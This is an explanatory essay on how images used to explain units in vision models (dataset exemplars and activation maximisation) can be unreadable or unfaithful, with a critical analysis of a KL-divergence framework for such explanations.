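# How images used to explain vision-model units fail: unreadable pictures and pictures that do not reflect the unit

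## Explaining a unit with images, and two ways it goes wrong

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. Training sets the weights of these computations, and nobody decides in advance what each internal number should stand for. To learn what a particular number responds to, researchers usually find images that make it high and look at them.

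The practice of explaining a unit with images comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a variety of pictures while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at certain orientations. Pictures that make a cell fire strongly are called its preferred stimuli. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys the equivalent methods for artificial networks. The two basic methods are to search a collection of photographs for those that produce a high activation in the unit, or to build an image from scratch that does. Either kind of image can fail as an explanation, because people may not recognize anything in it or may recognize something that has little to do with why the activation rose.

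### Units and activations

A unit is any internal quantity of the model that has one value per image, called the unit's activation. An image drives the unit when it makes the activation high. A neuron in a fully connected layer is a simple example. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in many networks, outputs zero if the sum is negative. The model's output for a class such as "bell pepper" is also a unit.

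Convolutional channels need an extra step. A channel applies the same small filter at every position, so it outputs a grid of numbers (an activation map) with one value per location, and researchers have to choose how to reduce the grid to a single number. The supplement to *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) lists four ways: the mean of the map, its maximum, the mean of its positive values, and the mean after downsampling that keeps local maxima. The mean suits low-level content like texture, which spreads over the whole image, while the maximum suits objects, which usually sit in one place. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) makes much the same distinction and warns that the mean can be the same for one strong spot and for many weak ones.

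How a channel's map is reduced to a single number can completely change which images are chosen to explain it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) ranks images for one channel by both the sum of the map and its highest single value. The top images by sum had a maritime theme, while the top images by maximum mostly showed dog legs with long fur. For another channel, ranking by the maximum gave bow ties and neckties, and ranking by the sum gave rounded shapes and the colour orange. The network and its weights were the same throughout, so the reduction is part of the definition of the unit, and two studies that reduce the map differently may be explaining different things under the same name.

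Many neurons and channels are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of content. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a channel of the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these concepts. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active components at a time. Each component corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations and is treated as a new unit, called an SAE feature, whose activation on an image is how strongly the component is active. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026)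 uses features of this kind and introduces them as monosemantic (one concept each), but later counts many of them as fine-grained, non-verbal or polysemantic. It seems safest to assume that an SAE feature is more likely than a neuron or channel to have one meaning, but not guaranteed to.

### Ranking photographs

Retrieval needs a trained model and a dataset, usually all or part of ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. The researcher runs every image through the model, records the unit's activation on each, and shows the K images with the highest activations, called the unit's top-K exemplars. Nguyen and colleagues say nine is a common choice for K, while Zhou and colleagues show four.

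Every exemplar is a real photograph, so viewers can nearly always say what is in it. The ranking covers the whole dataset, so viewers can also look further down the list to see which images activate the unit moderately or hardly at all.

A photograph contains many things, so it can be unclear which of them activated a unit. If a unit has a high activation on a picture of a bird on a tree branch, an example from Nguyen and colleagues, we can't tell from that picture whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. More photographs help only if some of them show birds without branches, and the top nine might not. The dataset may also lack the images that would activate the unit most, and the nine exemplars may all show just one of several kinds of content to which the unit responds.

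### Synthesising an image

The alternative, activation maximisation, treats the image itself as the thing to optimise, and its product is a feature visualisation. The procedure starts from an image $x_0$ of random noise. The researcher runs it through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and computes the gradient of the activation $a$ with respect to the pixels. For each pixel the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the activation, and how much it would help. All the pixels then move a small step that way, and the cycle repeats:

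$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the step size. The researcher stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a fixed number of steps. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps.

Run exactly as written, this method is very effective at raising the activation, but the images it produces are unreadable. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early image classifier AlexNet. The resulting image activated the unit strongly and the network classified it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looked like high-frequency noise.

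Part of the reason is that the procedure only increases the unit's activation and does not require the result to look like a picture. The space of possible pixel grids is enormous, and many of the grids that drive the unit look nothing like photographs (the theory comes later). In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) discusses this problem under the heading "Too many solutions!" and found that simple activation maximisation was not enough to give visual insight into networks that classify medical images.

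Networks are also sensitive to fine, small-amplitude patterns that people ignore. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) links the noise to this sensitivity, which also underlies adversarial examples. These are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the label the network gives them. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports that the noise patterns appear less often in models that are robust to adversarial examples, which supports the link.

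The architecture also contributes. Many layers shrink their input, either by skipping positions (strided convolution) or by combining neighbouring values (pooling). When the gradient passes backwards through such a layer, it gains a checkerboard pattern, which accumulates in the image. Olah and colleagues make this point, but say they do not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form.

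So in practice everybody regularises, which means adding something that pushes the image towards looking natural. It can be a penalty $R(x)$ on unwanted properties, so that the procedure maximises $a(x) - R(x)$. Or it can be an operation $r$, such as a slight blur, that the researcher applies to the image at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The most direct regularisers suppress high frequencies. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring does something similar implicitly. Both remove noise, but they also discourage real edges, which are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A gentler variant reduces high frequencies in the gradient rather than in the image, so fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps adding it.

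Other regularisers favour images that keep their effect when moved. Before computing the gradient at each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes tend to remove the effect of noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but not the effect of shapes. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that the random shift, or jitter, also makes the images crisper by counterbalancing the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that images made with jitter still have unnatural colours and repeated fragments that do not add up to a whole.

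A synthesised image can contain repeated fragments, such as pieces of pepper scattered all over a "bell pepper" image. Nguyen and colleagues raise two possible explanations. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin and never the whole vegetable. Or it may have learned the whole vegetable, but adding another patch of skin is easier than arranging one pepper when the image is optimised pixel by pixel. We can't tell from the image alone which explanation is right.

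The strongest regulariser is a generative prior, a trained image generator that limits the search to images it can produce. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the optimisation changes the generator's input code rather than the pixels directly. The resulting images look much more like photographs, but a viewer can no longer easily tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator's own biases.

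### The original case for synthesis

Optimising an image is more trouble than looking at photographs, but Olah and colleagues argue that it separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause. In the earlier example, the branch was in the photographs because birds sit on branches. If the unit responds to birds, gradient ascent from noise should produce feathers and a beak, but no branch. Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) make the same point about baseballs in *Neuron interpretation*, a lecture at the University of Washington. Photographs of baseballs make it hard to tell whether the model depends on the shape, the colour or the stitching, since every baseball has all three.

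This argument identifies a real weakness of retrieval, but it proves less than it seems to. Strictly speaking, the noise that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper also causes the activation. People want to know what causes the activation when the network processes photographs, and unconstrained ascent does not favour that cause over any other. Regularisers favour it by pulling the image towards natural ones, but natural images also contain the accompanying content, so a strong enough generator may well put the branch back.

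Olah and colleagues recognise this and place the methods on a spectrum. At one end is unregularised ascent, which avoids misleading correlations but produces images unlike anything the network receives in use. At the other end are dataset examples, which they treat as the extreme case of strong regularisation. Every point on the spectrum has at least one of the two problems. They also expected synthesised images and dataset examples to work well together, and their article repeatedly uses photographs to check interpretations of synthesised images.

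### The two failures and their definitions

Zhou and colleagues name two ways these images can fail. Images are *perceptually uninterpretable* when they deviate from the natural image distribution, the probability distribution from which ordinary photographs come. They are *mechanistically unfaithful* when they do not match the model. The abstract describes unfaithful images as unable to activate the model's features. The introduction sets a much stricter standard, describing them as failing to reflect how the model behaves.

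With the narrow gloss, the two failures are independent of each other, and an image can have either, both or neither.

| | Drives the unit | Does not drive the unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A bird photograph at the top of the ranking for a unit that responds to birds | The best match in a dataset that contains nothing to which the unit responds strongly |
| **Unreadable** | The noise that CaffeNet classifies as "bell pepper" | The random noise from which gradient ascent starts |

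When gradient ascent fails, it tends to produce unreadable pictures (bottom left of the table), while retrieval tends to return readable pictures that do not reflect the unit (top right). Zhou and colleagues argue that methods that search for a text prompt and have an image generator draw it tend to fail in the same way as retrieval. These methods can work for class outputs, which have names, but do worse on internal features that are hard to describe in words.

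Both definitions are stand-ins for what people care about. Researchers can at least hope to estimate how far an image is from natural images, but whether a person understands it is harder to measure, so they use the distance as a proxy for understanding. The proxy is imperfect because people can fail to understand an image that is close to natural images and can understand one that is far from them.

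People can get useful information from images that look unnatural. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people synthesised images for a channel and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and did better still when shown photographs instead of synthesised images. But a photograph can also be uninformative, because a viewer may be able to name every object in it and still not know which one the unit responds to.

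Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability is not the same as realism. They give the example of full-waveform inversion, which reconstructs velocity models from recorded waves. The raw recordings are real data, but people cannot read them, so closeness to real data would be the wrong standard and the reconstructed model would be a better reference. They also concede that a preference for natural-looking images may hide evidence that is unnatural but still relevant to the model. A method could therefore score well on naturalness partly by leaving such evidence out.

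### Four questions about faithfulness

Faithfulness in the wider sense, reflecting how the model behaves, covers at least four questions, and an image can do well on one and badly on another. Does the image activate the unit? Does the network process it as it processes natural images? Is the content that a viewer notices the content that matters? Do the images represent the unit's whole response?

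Whether an image drives the unit is the easiest thing to check, since the researcher only has to run the image through the model and read the unit's activation. The researcher must still decide what activation is high enough. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthesised images usually activate units far more than any photograph does. An activation that no photograph produces puts the unit in a state it never enters in ordinary use, and evidence about that state may not apply to ordinary use. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues tune each method until its images drive the unit about as strongly as the top photographs do, and only then compare how readable the images are.

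A high activation also does not show how the image produced it. The image could have activated units in earlier layers that photographs barely activate. Geirhos and colleagues argue that if a visualisation is meant to explain how a network handles natural input, the network should process it along a similar path to natural images. They accept that a useful visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features, such as fine texture, but by the layers that respond to parts of objects, the network should process the two similarly. Checking this requires measurements in the earlier layers, because the final unit's activation contains no information about the path.

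The viewer can also misread an image that does drive the unit, because the viewer sees only the image and not the gradient. In the example of the bird and the branch, the photograph drives the unit and the network processes it as the natural image it is, but the viewer may still pick the wrong object. Synthesised images can mislead viewers in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to drive the "impala" unit strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike, so the viewer may come away with a description that doesn't distinguish the two units.

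Units that respond to the absence of something are harder to explain with images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept when adding that concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron has a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and a positive input from something else that keeps it active when the concept is absent. A classifier's "Irish setter" output, for instance, could rise with a setter's snout and feet and fall with a spaniel's snout. Its top exemplars would then be natural photographs of setters that do activate the unit, but none would show the spaniel's snout, because that snout lowers the activation. A synthetic image optimised to maximise the activation would omit it for the same reason.

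Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this on a small network whose weights they set by hand. One unit responded to left-to-right motion and was inhibited by motion in the opposite direction. The highest-activating patches did not reveal the inhibition. Because they had set the weights, the researchers knew for certain that it was there, and such certainty is rare in this field. A toy network can't be used to estimate how often this happens in trained models, though they argue from other experiments that it is common. They recommend also looking for images that *minimise* the activation, measured before negative values are set to zero. After that step, an image that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that is irrelevant to it.

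A unit assigns a number to every possible image, and a handful of extreme images shows only the top of that range. Content that produces, for example, 70 per cent of the maximum activation may never appear among them, which is one of the criticisms that Borowski and colleagues record. Even at the top, there may be several kinds of content. A face-detecting unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces, but rerunning gradient ascent from new random noise often produces much the same picture.

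Olah and colleagues give an example of how a single image can mislead a viewer. For a channel in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, ordinary optimisation produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the channel was mostly responding to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset that activated the channel broadly supported this, and one of them showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur.

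## Theory: why optimisation leaves natural images and retrieval misrepresents strong responses

Zhou and colleagues propose explaining a unit with a probability distribution over images rather than a few extreme images. Roughly, this distribution makes the images that drive the unit more common and otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. Retrieval and optimisation then become two ways of approximating it, and one can ask how far each falls short. The mathematics is mostly standard and holds up, but the case that it measures what people need from an explanation is weaker.

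### The closest distribution that still drives the unit

Let $p$ be the natural image distribution and $s(x)$ the unit's activation on image $x$. An explanation is a distribution $q$, from which a researcher would draw images to show people. Zhou and colleagues measure how far $q$ has moved from $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(x)-\log p(x)\big]$$

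The difference in the brackets is the logarithm of how many times more probable an image is under $q$ than under $p$, and the divergence is its average over images drawn from $q$. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if $q$ assigns probability where $p$ assigns none. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

The requirement that images activate the unit can be a hard or soft constraint. A hard constraint requires every image from $q$ to have an activation above some threshold $m$. A soft constraint requires only that the average activation be at least $m$. In either case, the best explanation is the $q$ that diverges least from $p$ while satisfying the constraint.

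The hard problem has a short solution. Write $E$ for the set of images whose activation is above $m$, and $p(E)$ for the chance that a random natural image falls in it. For any $q$ confined to $E$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,E)\big)-\log p(E).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, and the one before it reaches its minimum of zero when $q$ is $p$ restricted to $E$. So the solution is $p$ with everything at or below $m$ removed and the rest scaled up until the probabilities sum to one. This is an idealised version of retrieval from an endless supply of photographs.

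For the soft problem, take a number $\beta\ge 0$ and define

$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra point of activation multiplies an image's probability by $e^\beta$, but no image disappears. Expanding the logarithm gives, for any $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]-\log Z(\beta).$$

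If $q$ has a mean activation of at least $m$, the right-hand side is at least $\beta m-\log Z(\beta)$. The distribution $q_\beta$ reaches that bound when its own mean activation is exactly $m$, so it is the unique solution. Finding the right $\beta$ is easy in principle, because the mean activation increases with $\beta$, at a rate equal to the variance of $s$ under $q_\beta$. If natural images average $m$ or more, $\beta$ is zero and $q$ is $p$. The argument needs $Z(\beta)$ to be finite. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is, because pixel values are bounded and so activations are too.

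Under both solutions, any two images with the same activation (above the threshold, in the hard case) keep the relative probabilities they had under $p$. If most of the bird pictures that drive a unit include a branch, most draws from $q$ will too. Olah and colleagues wanted synthesis to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it, but the KL framework deliberately does not make this distinction. Zhou and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that characterises how the feature reshapes the natural image distribution, and by that definition the branch belongs in the explanation. A researcher who wants to know how the unit would respond without the branch needs a different kind of evidence.

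### Hard and soft constraints at the same mean activation

Zhou and colleagues prove that the soft solution is never further from $p$ than the hard solution with the same mean activation. If the hard solution has mean activation $\mu$, it satisfies the soft constraint at level $\mu$, and the soft solution is the closest to $p$ of all distributions that satisfy that constraint. The two are equally close only if the threshold excluded nothing, because the soft solution gives some probability to every image that $p$ does. Similarly, a method that can search only over text prompts has fewer candidates than the unrestricted problem, so it can never get closer to $p$.

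Their next complaint about thresholds is that the images just above one dominate. They define boundary mass as the share of the probability above the threshold that lies within a small margin $\delta$ of it:

$$\mathrm{BM}_{m,\delta}(q)=\frac{q(m<s(x)<m+\delta)}{q(s(x)>m)}$$

For a small margin, this is approximately $\delta$ times the hazard rate, which is the density of activations at the threshold divided by the probability of exceeding it. The soft solution's hazard rate at the same threshold is never higher, because the factor $e^{\beta s}$ gives more weight to images further above the threshold.

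Suppose that a unit's activations over natural images follow a standard normal distribution and that the threshold is 3. The numbers in this example are invented, and activations in real networks need not behave this way. About one image in 741 passes the threshold, and the mean activation of the passing images is 3.28. Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{\beta s}$ shifts its mean to $\beta$ without changing its standard deviation, so the soft solution with the same mean has $\beta=3.28$, and its divergence from $p$ is $\beta^2/2$.

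| | Hard constraint | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| KL divergence from $p$ | 6.61 nats | 5.39 nats |
| Share of the mass above 3 that lies between 3 and 3.3 | 64% | 19% |
| Share of all mass below 3 | 0% | 39% |

The soft distribution is closer to $p$, and less of its mass above 3 lies near the threshold, as the theory requires. It can stay closer to $p$ because, as the last row shows, it reaches its average by mixing images that drive the unit harder with images that the hard constraint would reject. Boundary mass does not reflect this mixing because it is defined only above the threshold. A sample of four images from the soft distribution would typically include one or two of the weaker kind. These are useful for showing a range of responses, but they are a problem if each image is supposed to be good evidence of a strong response.

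Zhou and colleagues also argue that hard thresholds are unstable. Raising the threshold slightly, from $m_1$ to $m_2$, makes the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q_{m_1}\|\,q_{m_2})$ infinite, because images between the two thresholds have positive probability under $q_{m_1}$ and zero probability under $q_{m_2}$. Under the soft constraint, a small change in $\beta$ produces a divergence of about half the variance of $s$ times the square of the change, which approaches zero as the change does.

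The divergence is infinite in only one order of the two distributions. In the other order it is finite, and equals 0.33 nats in the Gaussian example if the threshold moves from 3 to 3.1. Total variation distance is therefore more informative. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it never exceeds 1. Moving the threshold from 3 to 3.1 changes the hard distribution by 0.28 on this measure, while raising the soft distribution's mean activation by the same amount changes it by only 0.04. For normally distributed activations, Zhou and colleagues prove that the hard distribution always changes faster per point of mean activation once the threshold is at or above the average, and that the difference grows without limit as the threshold rises.

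From this they conclude that a tiny change in the threshold can replace many of the selected images and change what a feature appears to mean. That seems too strong for retrieval as people practise it, because raising a threshold only removes images, and going from nine exemplars to ten keeps the original nine. The instability would matter more if a researcher drew a few images at random from those above the threshold, though even then different images might show the same content.

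### A test in two dimensions

To check these predictions, Zhou and colleagues used a distribution simple enough to handle exactly. An "image" here is a point in the plane, and $p$ is an equal mixture of four round Gaussian clusters centred at $(\pm2,\pm2)$, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The score depends only on the direction $\theta$ of the point from the origin:

$$s(x)=4\left[1-\cos\left(\theta(x)-\tfrac{\pi}{4}\right)\right]$$

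It is 0 in the direction of the top-right cluster, 4 in the directions of its two neighbours and 8 in the direction of the opposite cluster. For target means of 5, 6 and 7, they adjusted the threshold and $\beta$ until the hard and soft distributions both had the target mean. They then measured boundary mass with a margin of 0.05, the total variation distance from $p$, and how far each distribution moved when the target rose by 0.08.

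| Mean activation | Constraint | Boundary mass | Distance from $p$ | Change when target rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hard | 0.0103 | 0.2030 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Soft | 0.0101 | 0.1499 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Hard | 0.0140 | 0.4183 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Soft | 0.0104 | 0.3137 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Hard | 0.0186 | 0.6198 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Soft | 0.0083 | 0.5095 | 0.0187 |

The soft constraint does better in every comparison, though at a mean of 5 the boundary masses are nearly tied, at 0.0103 and 0.0101. Zhou and colleagues estimated the distributions from random samples and give no margin of error, so a difference that small may be sampling noise. By symmetry, the score already averages 4 under $p$, so raising the mean to 5 takes only a slight tilt, and a near tie is expected.

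None of the thresholds in this experiment is very demanding. For a hard constraint, the total variation distance from $p$ equals the share of $p$ that the threshold discards, so the distances in the table imply that the thresholds kept about 80, 58 and 38 per cent of the original distribution. Selecting nine exemplars from a million photographs keeps about 0.001 per cent. The argument about boundary mass concerns rare events, but here the hard distribution never had more than 2 per cent of its mass in the boundary shell. The experiment confirms the direction of the effects but gives little idea of their size in the conditions where people use retrieval.

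### What a finite pool can contain

Unlike the idealised hard constraint, retrieval can only return photographs that are in the dataset. In the Gaussian illustration, one photograph in 50,000 (the size of the usual ImageNet validation set) has an activation more than 4.11 standard deviations above the mean. For one in 1.28 million, roughly the size of the training set, the threshold is 4.80. A pool about 26 times as large therefore raises the threshold by less than 0.7 of a standard deviation, and a billion photographs would raise it only to about 6.0. If the content that drives a unit hardest is rarer than that, ranking more photographs is a very slow way to find it.

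Replacing the ranking with soft weights does not remove the limit. Suppose a researcher samples photographs from the pool, weighting each photograph $x_i$ in proportion to $e^{\beta s(x_i)}$. Zhou and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ grows, all the weight moves to the photograph with the highest activation in the pool, or is shared equally among those that tie. The true soft distribution would keep shifting to images with higher activations. With $\beta=6$ in the Gaussian example, its mean activation would be 6, but a pool of 1.28 million photographs almost certainly contains nothing that high, so the weights concentrate on the few photographs with the highest activations. Zhou and colleagues describe this as winner-takes-most behaviour and say that it often collapses to a few extreme prototypes.

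This is compatible with their other criticism, that thresholds select images that only just activate the unit, because the two claims use different reference points. If activations are again normally distributed, the cutoff for the nine top exemplars from 1.28 million photographs is about 4.34 standard deviations above the mean, so all nine are extreme compared with ordinary photographs. Images above that cutoff exceed it by only about 0.21 standard deviations on average, so most of the nine are also close to it. "Barely activated" therefore has to mean barely past the cutoff. A top exemplar is a weak activator by the dataset's standards only if the unit responds to hardly anything in the dataset.

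Which objection matters more depends on the unit and on the cutoff the researcher chooses. A loose cutoff, such as the top 1 per cent, returns mostly moderate responses and few of the strongest, while a strict one returns only the strongest. If a few photographs activate the unit much more than all the others, they will lie far above the cutoff, which weakens the objection about the boundary and strengthens the one about prototypes. SAE features are inactive on most images, so there is little reason to expect their activations to follow a normal curve, and the numbers above are not estimates for them.

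### Why the optimum is not a typical image

Optimisation does not have the pool's limit, since it can reach any grid of pixels, but its results do leave the natural images behind. Geirhos and colleagues describe a clear distribution shift between feature visualisations and photographs, clear enough for a classifier to exploit. Zhou and colleagues trace the departure to the form of the objective. Regularised activation maximisation looks for the peak of $s(x)-\lambda R(x)$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty $R$. Exponentiating does not change which image wins, so the same image is also the mode, meaning the point of highest density, of

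$$\pi(x)\propto e^{-\lambda R(x)}\,e^{s(x)}.$$

This procedure differs from the soft solution, $p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$, in two ways. It uses the penalty in place of the natural image distribution, and it returns the peak of the resulting distribution, whereas the framework requires samples.

The probabilistic reading of activation maximisation is older than the KL framework. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) combined a prior over images, $p(x)$, with a condition $p(y|x)$ that a chosen unit $y$ should respond. Nguyen and colleagues present the resulting sampler, which changes the image at each step by

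$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\nabla\log p(y|x_t)+\epsilon_2\nabla\log p(x_t)+N(0,\epsilon_3^2).$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards one on which the chosen unit is the most active in its layer. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards a generic realistic image, and the last term adds random noise so that the procedure keeps exploring instead of climbing to a peak and staying there. Without the $\epsilon_2$ term, nothing keeps the image close to natural ones, and the procedure can produce what *Plug & Play Generative Networks* calls "fooling" examples, which nobody can recognise but which satisfy the condition very well. The noise image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper is one of these.

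A handmade penalty is a crude replacement for $p$. Total variation, for example, gives the highest probability to a flat field of one colour, and equal probability to a face and a smooth smear with the same total variation. Zhou and colleagues point out that the optimised image mixes what the unit responds to with what lowers the penalty, and a viewer cannot separate them.

Even with a perfect prior, optimisation could produce an atypical image, because in a space with many dimensions the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike anything drawn from it. The standard example is a Gaussian with $d$ independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is highest at the origin, but the square of each coordinate averages 1, so the squared length of a draw is close to $d$ and its length is close to $\sqrt d$. There is hardly any volume near the origin, and the volume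 at a given radius grows so fast with the radius that almost all the probability lies in a thin shell. The Gaussian annulus theorem, which *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) restates, bounds the probability outside a shell of given thickness, and the bound does not get worse as $d$ grows.

Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for how rarely a draw comes near the peak. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

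$$P\left(\|X\|\le\alpha\sqrt d\right)\le\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\alpha^2)^2}{4}\,d\right).$$

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If these were independent standard Gaussian variables, a random draw would typically lie about 388 from the peak of the density. The probability of a draw lying within half that distance would be at most $\exp(-21{,}168)$, a decimal with more than 9,000 zeros after the point.

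*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives a visual example, a Gaussian model centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet samples from the model never resemble it. The effect does not require 150,000 dimensions. *Bayesian inference* (2024) includes an example with 100,000 random vectors of only 30 coordinates, and concludes that in high-dimensional spaces the mode is likely to be very atypical of random draws.

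Photographs are not Gaussian noise, so the argument also needs evidence from a realistic model of images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) provide some in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. They stopped this process partway and steered the remaining steps towards regions of high density, using an approximation that finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data. Even so, when they compared the steered images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, on a model of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, none of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood.

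The high-likelihood images did not look like photographs. They were blank when the steering began at a high noise level, looked like cartoon drawings when it began at a moderate level, and were blurry when it began at a low level. The training sets contained no cartoons. The same held for larger models of faces, churches and ImageNet pictures. In a separate test, blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images with different amounts of blur, the model's likelihood had a 97 per cent correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size.

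The peaks of real image models are atypical, as the Gaussian example suggests, in that they are too simple. With a perfect natural prior, activation maximisation should therefore produce images that are smoother and plainer than photographs, so this argument does not account for high-frequency noise. That noise comes from a missing or badly chosen prior, which is a separate fault and needs a different remedy. An atypical image can also be easy to read, since people readily understand cartoons and often find them clearer than photographs.

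A single thin shell is also a poor model of natural images. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all draws have about the same distance from the centre and about the same log density per dimension. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) trains a network to estimate the log probability of an image, and reports that both the probability of natural images and their local dimensionality vary significantly with content. Natural images therefore have no single typical level of probability against which to judge a synthesised image. The figure of $\exp(-21{,}168)$ illustrates how far a mode can be from typical draws, but it is not an estimate for photographs.

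Running the optimisation several times may not help. Zhou and colleagues show that if an imperfect optimiser nearly always ends within some radius of the peak, its outputs miss almost everything the distribution would normally produce, unless that radius is comparable to the shell's. With a radius that large, the procedure is closer to sampling than to optimising. Their proof assumes that the runs end near the same peak, so it does not cover objectives that have many separate peaks or that reward images for differing from each other. Such objectives could give more varied results.

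Zhou and colleagues used the four-cluster distribution again to compare retrieval, regularised optimisation and EnergyDPS, their diffusion-based sampler for the soft distribution. They tuned all three methods to match at mean scores of 5, 6 and 7. Retrieval returned points crowded near its cutoff, optimisation ended far from $p$, and EnergyDPS had the lowest KL divergence at all three scores.

The set-up makes the result for optimisation almost inevitable. The regulariser was the negative of the point's vertical coordinate, so it rewarded points for being higher up. The score depends only on direction, so neither part of the objective drew points towards the four clusters. Total variation is a poor model of photographs, but it is at least related to them. EnergyDPS, by contrast, used the exact gradient of the log density at every noise level, which nobody has for natural images. Two dimensions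 are also too few for the argument about peaks, because about 22 per cent of draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian fall within half of $\sqrt d$ of the centre. The experiment shows that a bad prior gives bad results, but it does not test whether modes misrepresent distributions of images.

### Whether a smaller divergence means a more readable picture

Zhou and colleagues measure interpretability by KL divergence from $p$, with smaller values meaning more interpretable, and call the theorem about hard and soft constraints an "interpretability gap". The name is questionable because, as the derivation shows, the hard solution's divergence from $p$ is exactly $-\log p(E)$, which depends only on how rare the activating images are.

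KL divergence penalises rare content, which is often easy to read. Suppose one unit responds to clear pictures of zebras, which make up one photograph in 10,000, and another responds to out-of-focus foliage, which makes up one in ten. Under the hard constraint, the zebra unit has a divergence of 9.2 nats and the foliage unit 2.3, yet anybody could say what the zebra pictures have in common, and many people would struggle with the foliage.

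The same objection applies to hard and soft constraints for a single unit. Every image from the hard distribution is a natural image that passed the threshold, as is every photograph that retrieval returns. In the Gaussian example, the soft distribution is 1.22 nats closer to $p$ because it includes more of the common, weaker images. The theorem is about how much the mix of images changes, so there is no reason to think that each picture has become easier to understand.

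One problem is that a divergence compares whole distributions, whereas people judge one image at a time. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) makes this point about image compression, where engineers impose similar constraints. It argues that realism under such a constraint is a property of the ensemble, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single image is realistic. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) adds that zero divergence is sufficient for perfect realism but corresponds to an ideal observer with an infinite stream of examples. Zero divergence is much stricter than necessary for an observer who sees one image or a few, and someone looking at a unit's exemplars usually has between four and nine.

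The divergence of a small set of images from $p$ is not a useful measure. If $p$ is continuous, it gives zero probability to any finite list of images, so the divergence is infinite both for nine synthesised patterns of noise and for nine photographs chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this in their two-dimensional comparison and avoid the problem by replacing each sample point with a small Gaussian before computing the divergence. They could sum the result over a grid in two dimensions, but this is not practical with 150,528 coordinates.

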